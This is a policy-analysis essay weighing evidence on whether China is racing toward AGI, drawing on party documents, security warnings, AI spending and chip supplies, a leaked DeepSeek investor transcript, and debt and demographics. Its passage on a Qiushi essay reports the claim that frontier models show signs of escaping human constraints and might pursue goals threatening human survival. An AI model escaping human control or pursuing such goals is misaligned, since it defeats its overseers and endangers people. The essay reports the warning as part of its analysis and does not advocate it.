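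ChinaTalk judges that the Skeptic won its debate with the Believer, mainly because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The Skeptic also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy, and rightly, since a remark meant to reassure foreigners is poor evidence. Instructions to Chinese officials are better evidence because officials who are misled might do the wrong thing.

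The Jamestown Foundation believes that AGI is a settled aim for Beijing, which pursues it alongside wider use of AI. In its account, wider use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research brings independence from foreign technology. Some analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also see AGI as an established Chinese goal, pursued alongside wider use.

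The best support for this view comes from local government. In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power, open training data and research on brain-inspired systems. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering several branches of AGI research. The phrase in the 2026 national plan closely resembles Beijing's, which fits Jamestown's account of an idea that started in the cities and later reached national policy. The Skeptic replies that the details of the local programmes are mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

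Jamestown's case is weaker where it relies on documents that do not mention AGI. It treats the lack of any mention in 2018 as an unstated ambition, and Xi's general remarks in 2025 as a "tacit endorsement". By that standard, almost any speech in favour of advanced technology would count as support for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, and ChinaTalk, have better support for their claim that Beijing has set no target, but they were writing before the 2026 plan, and AGI now has a place in national policy.

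The two sides disagree more about whether Beijing wants AGI than about whether it is racing to build it. A government can want AGI without racing, and the word "explore", with no deadline attached, suggests that this is Beijing's position. A government could also race without any interest in human-level machines, by trying to always have the most capable model. The published plans make it less likely that the leadership has ordered officials to race, but they leave companies considerable freedom, and some company leaders openly aim at AGI.

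A secret programme would not appear in these documents. Five-year plans have to reach thousands of local officials and businesses, so their drafters have good reason to leave out anything they want to hide from Washington. Someone who suspects a hidden project would learn more from chip purchases, electricity use and the movements of leading researchers than from rereading the plan.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

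In the autumn of 2026 Chinese officials and party writers turned to the dangers of AI. Xi had already said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily and always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). Then, on 13 September, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay in the magazine *China Cyberspace*. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the six risks he described:

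1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks much easier. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies can gather secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak them by putting sensitive information into foreign products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use export restrictions and closed systems to hold others back.
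5. Biased or opaque algorithms disrupt public administration, and the law cannot keep up.
6. AI is changing warfare, and the side with better algorithms will have the initiative.

Chen's essay "doesn't mention human extinction", as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. His ranking of the risks partly reflects his job, since his ministry is responsible for political security and counter-espionage. He asked for a risk control system to be set up soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), but he did not suggest that China should develop AI more slowly. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and names innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

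American AI executives were talking at the time about pacing frontier AI development. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown even as it issued its own warnings about AI. Chen's list helps explain why. At least two of his six risks, foreign restrictions and military inferiority, get worse if China falls behind, so an official who fears them has a motive to speed up.

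Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, gives both countries a reason to hold back, and other Chinese texts do mention it. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, also published in September, names loss of control as a risk, according to Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance. The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, interviewed him in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). Miailhe also said that the race had to slow down, which would require agreement between China and the United States. The Paper was willing to publish that view, though as the opinion of a foreign guest.

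The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during a *zhineng baofa*, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities that could result from recursive self-improvement, for example. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

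According to jacquesthibs, Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. But Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that the journal put on its website 11 days later, repeats the sentence word for word. The editors evidently stood by it, but that does not mean the Politburo has adopted it.

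Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. They include better tools for detecting risks, clear red lines, help for poorer countries and "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. Because rival governments distrust each other, Qing Yuan advises starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down, but wants risk control to keep pace with innovation, which is close to Xi's position.

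It is hard to tell how sincere the warning is. The essay supports China's diplomacy, since Qing Yuan goes on to criticise export controls and promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. A government with no fear of AI could easily have published the same words, so publishing them does not show that the fear is real. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members, so the warning that AI could threaten human survival was probably not meant just to impress foreigners. The essay is some evidence that people near the top of the party take loss of control seriously. If the leaders share that fear, China is more likely to be in an assurance game, in which it would prefer to hold back if the United States did too.

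None of these texts says what China would do if the United States slowed down. They date from a period when the United States was ahead and showed no sign of stopping. An official could cite them to support either matching American restraint or seizing the initiative while the United States hesitated. A plan that runs to 2030 also does not bind Beijing until then. The 2021 plan mentioned AI only six times, yet the State Council launched "AI+" before that plan ended.

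## What China spends, buys and builds

Party documents record what Chinese leaders want their officials to pursue. Spending is stronger evidence of priorities, because a government or company that puts money into one aim has less for others. But spending reveals priorities only where the spender had real alternatives, and China has built its AI industry during a chip shortage that the United States helped cause.

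### The money on each side

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings. The Chinese sums usually compared with this cover different periods and kinds of funding. ChinaTalk's Believer cites three. In early 2025 the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba promised more than 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware. The state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan over five years in equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, which dates from 2024, holds $47 billion. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, adds a national AI fund, overseen by two ministries, that started with 60 billion yuan.

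Alibaba's capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third, as 饶 reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). The third-quarter figure equals $7.5 billion and was 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

| Spender | Kind of money | Sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
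| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Company | $650 billion | 2026 | $650 billion |
| Alibaba, as planned | Company | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) | Three years from 2025 | $17.5 billion |
| Alibaba, as spent | Company | 118 billion yuan ($17.6 billion) | April to September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Bank of China | State-owned bank | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | Five years from 2025 | $28 billion |
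| Third chip fund | State fund | $47 billion | From 2024 | Not fixed |
| National AI fund | State fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | From 2025 | Not fixed |

Alibaba is spending at twice the rate it planned. Not all of the money goes to AI, and the company says more expensive components account for some of the increase. Its current rate of spending is about a fifth of the average for the four American companies.

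The Bank of China's trillion yuan is the hardest figure to compare with the others. Borrowers have to repay much of it, and it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. A company that borrows from the bank to build a data centre may report the same money again as its own capital spending.

Even if both state funds spent everything they have in a single year, adding Alibaba's current rate of spending and the bank's yearly average would bring the total to only about $118 billion, less than a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an order by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That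 order is the best recent sign of what such companies will pay, and adding all of it still leaves the Chinese total under a quarter of the American figure.

### Each country's share of the world's chips

Computing power is easier to compare than money, because a yuan and a dollar buy different amounts of labour and concrete. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI, a research group, based the estimate on customs records and domestic production figures.

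China's share is lower when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country.

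Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese companies own 5 percent of that legally, smuggled chips raise their share to about 7 percent on the low estimate, 9 percent on the middle one and 14 percent on the high one. The range is wide, as one would expect from an estimate based mainly on indictments, journalism and oddities in trade statistics. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of servers leaving for China.

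All these shares also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI excludes them from its smuggling estimate because renting was generally legal. According to the Associated Press, the American rule of November 2026 that restricts such renting also requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their users. If the data centres comply, the US government should know much better how much compute Chinese companies use abroad.

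China cannot soon make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 23 million for Nvidia's output, or less than 4 percent as much. The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign-made memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep China from buying the machines that print the densest circuits, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030.

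Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of what scale is possible despite these limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and other evidence that it cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Lack of will or lack of chips

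Low spending could reflect either choice or constraint, and the debaters in ChinaTalk disagreed about which in early 2025. The Believer said that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small sites that often stood partly idle. The Skeptic thought China lacked investors who believed in AGI.

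Chinese companies may also have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to the capital markets. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla. State subsidies go to whole industries and attract many competitors, which holds down profits and share prices. Even a Chinese founder who believed in AGI as firmly as any American would find it harder to raise $100 billion.

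Weak demand and short supply both reduce the number of chips that companies buy, but only short supply pushes up their price. In mainland China, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, roughly three times as much as a year earlier, according to a source quoted by AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American controls ban from China altogether, cost more than 20 million yuan. Costlier components explain some of the rise, but buyers with little interest in computing power would not pay such prices or deal with smugglers.

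The price is weaker evidence of what the buyers want the chips for. A company that needs to serve more chatbot users will bid for chips as eagerly as one training a frontier model. Alibaba attributes its spending partly to the ordinary processors it expects customers' AI agents to need, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that investments in AI compute should pay for themselves within three years, according to 饶. That is a normal commercial reason to build data centres, and it would apply even if AI never became much more capable.

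After the American rule on remote access came out in November, Wu told analysts that changes in compute policy around the world would affect Alibaba's plans for data centres, and that the company might lower both its long-term compute target and its total investment. If it does, an observer who sees only the lower spending could easily mistake it for a loss of ambition, though nothing suggests that Wu had become less interested in AI. Alibaba's finances also limit its investment, as the company spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it brought in during the quarter.

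For the state, a better test is how it shares out the chips the country already has. A shortage limits the total, but Beijing can still choose whether to concentrate them in one or two laboratories or spread them around. So far it has mostly spread them. Many cities issue vouchers that typically pay 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computing power, according to American Affairs. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and the largest, in Hangzhou, is worth $1.1 million. Such sums help a start-up adapt an existing model, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a site like Horinger.

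CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a more centralised effort, a national network launched in 2022 that pools computing power across the country, much like an electrical grid. The network makes it easier for Beijing to direct capacity to a single project later. For now, though, it is meant to supply many users. The essay in American Affairs concludes that the central government has not committed to any single approach to AI.

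The scattering may not be entirely Beijing's choice, because provinces and cities compete to attract AI companies and each wants its own data centres. It is still the best evidence in the spending record that the state was not trying to build the most capable model first. The evidence the Skeptic used is now slightly out of date. Huawei's chips are weaker than an H100, so Horinger must have well over 81,000 of them, which is close to the scale the Skeptic said nobody in China was attempting.

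### The chips Beijing kept out

When a government turns down chips it could have, a shortage can't explain why it goes without them. But Nvidia's Chinese sales can also fall because the United States restricts them. Epoch AI attributes a pause in official shipments in 2025 to tighter American controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, so the pause alone isn't evidence of Chinese reluctance.

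The H200 is a much better test, because Chinese companies want it for training and no Chinese chip yet matches it. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Yet by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval to enter the mainland, according to two Reuters sources. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

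An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s, or about two thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. That number may be too high. If Nvidia had sold the entire stockpile in the quarter that ended in October, its $2.4 billion of licensed sales would work out at $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the market price. But Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier or to buyers elsewhere. A stockpile half that size would still be very large by Chinese standards.

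Beijing also seems to have acted against less powerful chips. According to Kharon, a risk research company, the Financial Times reported in May 2026, within days of a summit between Trump and Xi, that China had moved to ban Nvidia gaming chips. Gaming chips can run AI models, but few companies would choose them to train a frontier model, so the move is weaker evidence than Beijing's treatment of the H200.

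Caution about powerful AI is an unlikely motive for China's limits on H200 purchases. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of the chips, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models. For inference, or running existing models, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors, according to AsiaOne. A government afraid of more capable AI would have allowed H200s for inference and restricted them for training, because training produces more capable models.

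The same arrangement would also make sense for a government protecting its own chip industry. Companies do more and more inference, so reserving it for Chinese processors gives Huawei a large and growing market. A small quota of Nvidia chips keeps Chinese laboratories from falling too far behind. The city of Beijing's vouchers also favor domestic suppliers, repaying 40 percent of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30 percent for foreign.

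But protection explains less than it seems to, because Huawei can't make enough memory-equipped chips to meet demand and so would have lost few sales to imports in 2026. It stood to lose programmers instead. Developers who train models on Nvidia chips write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and the more they write for it, the harder it is to switch. Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that American supplies would last, even before Nvidia's unexplained halt in November.

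Whatever its motive, the policy deprives China of computing power. Three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A leadership convinced that AGI would arrive in two years and decide the balance of power would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of training chips in a warehouse to help Huawei's software. Leaving them there is close to a costly signal, an act that a state with other intentions would have to give up too much to imitate. It suggests a lack of urgency, but China could still race later on its own hardware.

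Refusing H200s hurt Chinese companies less than it might seem while they could still use American chips in Malaysia or Thailand. Now that Washington is closing that route, each H200 kept out of the mainland is a greater loss to them. If Beijing continues to refuse the chips through 2027, the case that it is not racing will be much stronger. If it quickly lets them in, the refusals of 2026 will look more like a policy that Beijing could maintain because its companies had other sources.

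### The DeepSeek transcript

The fullest account of what a leading Chinese laboratory wants is the leaked transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and investors, which lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. The transcript spread across Chinese social media in July 2026. 李 and 温 (2026) obtained a copy for the newspaper National Business Daily and reported on it in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told them that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. DeepSeek did not officially confirm the document (Feng, 2026, *Low profile, high AI ambition*). Investors who attended are good witnesses to what Liang said, but they have a financial interest in the company he was praising.

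According to the transcript, DeepSeek works only on what Liang calls the main line to AGI. He regards products for consumers and businesses as by-products, and he won't make video generators because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence. In Liang's view, progress comes in stages. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026. Next they must learn continually, as people do, instead of stopping when training ends. After that, he expects a model to be able to research and build its own successor.

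DeepSeek is already working towards a mild form of recursive self-improvement. Liang said he wants the company's next model to be useful first of all for DeepSeek's own research, because he thinks that is the fastest way to AGI, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a collection of extracts. He expects the change to be long and gradual.

Liang also said that DeepSeek wanted to build larger models but lacked the computing power. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-class chips (Nvidia's Hopper generation), most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He chose the size of each model by working out what his chips could train. To match the largest American models, he would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting any for research. That many 950s would be nearly a fifth of all those Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liang thought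 that Chinese chips would soon have good enough software, and that the bottleneck was how many of them the factories could produce.

He was less consistent about the gap with the United States. He variously put it at 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months, then summed it up as two years behind with a twentieth of the compute. He hoped to shorten it to six or three months, and to overtake American companies in some areas. These are rough guesses made in conversation, and later tests of other Chinese models suggest shorter lags.

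DeepSeek, at least, spent little because it was constrained. Liang was raising money, which gave him an incentive to say he lacked it, but he also told investors things that few of them would have wanted to hear, such as that full commercialisation was very far off and that talking about product plans in the past three years would have wasted time. His remarks on chips also agree with the prices and production figures above.

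In the transcript, Liang calls "restraint" his core strategy, by which he means restraint in seeking profit. He did not offer to hold back on capability. DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, gives its models away and leaves competition for consumers to others. He thinks these choices make AGI more likely.

DeepSeek is plainly pursuing AGI, but it is less clear from what he said whether it is also racing. His staff seldom work overtime, because he thinks research needs a relaxed atmosphere, and he hopes DeepSeek will be one of several very large AI companies.

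The Chinese state has a share in this project. DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan from investors including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the national AI fund, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan and the other investors roughly 30 billion, but 林 does not give the size of the fund's stake. The fund's investment makes it harder to treat DeepSeek's aims as purely private, because officials had a chance to learn what Liang intended and chose to back him. But the whole round equaled only a little over 1 percent of the four American companies' spending for the year, and a minority stake in a promising company is a normal investment for a fund of this kind.

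### What other companies want

Several other Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. In statements ChinaTalk collected, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot calls AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, describes research on superintelligence and how to align it, and wants his company to lead the world. American Affairs finds that the chief executives of both companies expect to reach AGI by enlarging language models, as their American counterparts do.

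Alibaba's Eddie Wu also calls AGI his company's ultimate goal, but he describes it in commercial terms. He defines it as AI that can do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and considers it worth building because wages make up half of the world's output. This goal gives Alibaba a reason to build very capable AI, but it doesn't imply that reaching AGI a few months after an American company would be a disaster.

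Tencent's aims are unclear. It has invested in Zhipu and DeepSeek and shared in the order for 3 million graphics cards, but a company that just wanted good AI for its own apps would do the same. Others have been openly sceptical. Baidu's Robin Li said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there, and investor Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, backed away from building its own foundation models.

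A start-up's talk of AGI is weak evidence of its intentions, since such talk attracts researchers and investors. Liang's commitment is easier to believe because he has given up revenue at DeepSeek to pursue AGI and put in 20 billion yuan of his own money. Wu's statement is harder to judge, because Alibaba would need most of the same data centres just to run a profitable cloud business.

### Doing more with less compute

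All of this treats compute as a measure of how hard a country is trying. That measure is less reliable than it was when better models came mainly from larger training runs, because algorithmic progress lets developers get the same ability from less computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

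DeepSeek could carry out a training run of that size. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so 20,000 of them working at 40 percent of that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. If Anthropic's models are typical of the largest American ones, Liang may therefore have needed fewer than the 50,000 GB300s he asked for to match them.

The calculation assumes that DeepSeek could use its chips as well as Anthropic does, and that it would stop all its other work for five months. The second condition is harder to meet, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which all use chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab with twenty times the chips can test many more ideas in a year, even if its final training run is no larger than a rival's.

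Brookings describes several ways Chinese laboratories save compute. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for any one question. Sparse attention lets a model skip the less relevant parts of a long text. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer digits, and Moonshot has extended it to training. DeepSeek's V3.2 used a new kind of sparse attention and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less compute.

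Liang says he does this work to train larger models with the chips he has, since each operation then takes less chip time. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of ambition for a company that is short of chips. A better measure would be the share of its chips that a company keeps for research and training when it could rent them out. By that measure, DeepSeek is one of the most determined laboratories in either country, and Alibaba, with a far larger budget, might rank well below it.

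Chinese companies also save compute by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to Claude on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts. Brookings thinks that distillation explains only part of the Chinese results, since the laboratories also publish innovations of their own. To the extent that distillation does explain the results, Chinese laboratories need a stronger American model to copy if they are to keep progressing at their present level of spending. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories that wanted to keep up their pace would have to do more of the exploration themselves, with chips that they have had great trouble getting.

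## Whether debt and ageing limit AI ambitions

Washington can ease China's chip shortage, and Chinese factories may eventually end it, so the shortage is an unreliable limit on what China can do. Public debt and an ageing population look like more durable limits. If they prevented China from paying for a race, an American government could rely on Chinese restraint without knowing China's intentions. But both could also give China more reason to race. A heavily indebted government has less to spend but a greater need for the growth that AI might bring. A country with fewer workers has more pensions to pay per worker, and more reason to replace workers with machines.

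### What China owes

The size of China's government debt depends on what counts as government. *Here is why China's debt level won't limit macro policy space* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the State Council's total as 102.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. That total, about 73 percent of GDP, leaves out most of the debt of local government financing vehicles, which are companies that cities and provinces set up to borrow for roads, land development and other projects.

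The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its members' finances, publishes a wider measure that counts these vehicles and state-guided investment funds. In the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its staff put this "augmented" debt at 126.6 percent of GDP in 2025. For comparisons between countries, the IMF uses a narrower definition in its *Fiscal Monitor*, a regular survey of public finances:

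| Government debt, percent of GDP | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| China, narrower IMF measure | 99.2 | 123.8 |
| China, augmented | 126.6 | 153.7 |
| United States | 123.9 | 138.9 |
| Japan | 206.5 | 193.9 |
| Russia | 17.2 | 27.2 |

Global Times argues that China has ample room to spend because its debt will be around 107 percent of GDP in 2026, compared with 126 percent for the United States. On the augmented measure, however, China's figure for that year is 135 percent, higher than America's. This comparison is slightly unfair to China because the American figure leaves out publicly owned companies. The newspaper has an obvious motive to reassure its readers, so its optimism is weaker evidence than its admission that cleaning up local debt may limit government spending in the short term.

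Debt ratios are a poor guide to AI ambitions. Russia has by far the lowest ratio of the four countries, yet according to American Affairs, only the United States and China can compete at the frontier.

The cost of borrowing matters more than the debt ratio, and China borrows at low rates. In 2025 the Chinese government paid 1.8 percent on ten-year bonds, down from 3 percent in 2020, while the American government paid 4.3 percent. Chinese rates are low partly because prices are falling, and falling prices make old debts harder to repay. Even so, the IMF's projections imply that the Chinese economy will grow by 3.8 percent in 2026 before adjusting for inflation, about twice the interest rate on those bonds.

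The IMF's directors advise China to keep stimulating its economy until deflation has clearly ended, and only then to reduce its deficits. They want more of the money to support consumption and the property market, and less to go to inefficient investment and industrial subsidies. On this view, China can borrow more now, but an AI programme would have to compete for the money with spending on pensioners and home buyers.

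### The property slump and local governments

Debt most plausibly holds back AI in China through local governments, which used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers. According to the IMF, financing from land sales fell from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2025. That drop was worth about 2.4 trillion yuan in 2025, twelve times what the Bank of China plans to provide for AI in an average year. Continuum Economics' *China LGFV Repair Rather Than Reboot*, a consultancy note, predicts no major rebound in construction over the next few years, because China has too many homes and an ageing population needs fewer new ones. Beijing is restructuring 10 trillion yuan of debt held by local governments' financing vehicles, which may let the vehicles borrow a little more.

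Local governments also pay for much of China's industrial policy. About 80 percent of the competition for state support takes place at the local level, according to CSIS. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, expected Beijing to miss its "AI+" targets because he thought indebted local governments could not make up for a fall in venture capital. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had dropped to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2025, its lowest in a decade. He added that AI needs more patient investors than the mobile apps of the 2010s did. Payment apps already worked and only had to find users, whereas a hospital may need years of development before it can use AI routinely.

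Singer's argument is about diffusion, which needs money in thousands of places. Frontier research needs money in only a few places, and the shortage there has eased. Outside investors put roughly 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) into DeepSeek in June 2026, almost as much as all Chinese AI start-ups had raised in the quarter that worried Singer. Local debt could therefore slow the AI projects in factories and hospitals that Beijing emphasises but do little to stop the laboratories that worry Washington.

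The property slump also pushes money towards technology. According to CSIS, Beijing is investing in technology and manufacturing to offset the downturn. Savers who have lost faith in housing have turned to shares. Hong Kong had 114 new listings in 2025, which raised $37 billion. This money helps makers of batteries and robots as well as AI companies, so it is weak evidence of interest in frontier AI.

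Local officials have their own reasons to keep spending. As American Affairs explains, they win promotion by producing visible results in industries that Beijing favours. Provinces that want money from the national AI fund usually have to commit some of their own. Hangzhou is preparing a $13 billion AI fund, larger than the national fund's initial $8.2 billion. When many cities invest in the same industry, the country can end up with too many small data centres and struggling start-ups.

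According to *People's Daily*, Xi complained at a conference on urban policy in July 2025 that proposals for new projects always named AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province had to develop those industries. The IMF's directors have also called for stronger incentives against local overinvestment.

Xi was objecting to duplication, which does not imply a loss of interest in AI. He also mentioned electric vehicles, an industry in which China leads the world, and the State Council issued its detailed plan for "AI+" the next month. Limits on duplicated projects might even help frontier research, because chips and electricity that would have been spread across many cities could go to fewer and larger sites. Beijing already steers data centres towards eight computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. A fall in local AI investment would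 therefore be hard to interpret without knowing where the chips had gone instead.

### What American debt has done to American AI

The United States also has poor finances, so it is a useful test of whether debt prevents a country from racing. In February, the Congressional Budget Office forecast in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that the federal government would spend $1.04 trillion on net interest in the 2026 fiscal year, against $885 billion on defence, and that interest would rise from 3.3 percent of GDP to 4.6 percent by 2036. The deficit for the year reached $2 trillion instead of the forecast $1.85 trillion, and interest costs rose 11 percent, according to Revell's *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge* (2026).

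Measures that include state and local governments look no better. The IMF expects all levels of American government to borrow 8.5 percent of GDP in 2026, up from 7.1 percent in 2025, according to a Chinese financial news site (李, 2026, *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫*). The IMF also expects their interest payments to reach 5.3 percent of GDP, up from 2.8 percent before the pandemic (AsiaOne, 2026, *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation*).

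Despite this, four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a year. They use their own revenue and private investors' money, so public debt affects them mainly by raising interest rates. A race financed this way also makes the government's existing debt more expensive. According to AsiaOne, the causes of this year's rise in government borrowing costs include strong demand for investment and faster-than-expected AI growth, alongside oil prices and inflation. The average yield on ten-year bonds in the G7, a group of large rich economies, rose by more than 1.1 percentage points between February and September.

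Debt may also make the United States less willing to slow AI development. *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes* (Lawder and Shalal, 2026) reports that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said in October that American officials "very much rely on strong growth" to reduce the debt. She doubted that growth could do so fast enough without tax rises or spending cuts. Much of that growth has come from AI. CSIS calculates that without investment in computers and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Telling the industry to stop would put at risk the growth that officials are counting on.

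America's debt has not restrained its AI companies so far. A loss of investor confidence could restrain them much faster than debt, and 李 reports that a fall in the prices of AI-related assets is one of the IMF's main worries. China's laboratories depend less on financial markets, but its large technology companies also sell shares to American investors.

### Fewer workers, more machines

In the middle projection of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024), China's population aged 15 to 64 falls by about a quarter between 2025 and 2050, from roughly 980 million to 750 million. Japan's also falls by about a quarter and Russia's by about an eighth, while the United States' grows by a few percent. Most of China's decline comes after 2035, too late to greatly affect a contest that many AI developers expect to be decided within a few years.

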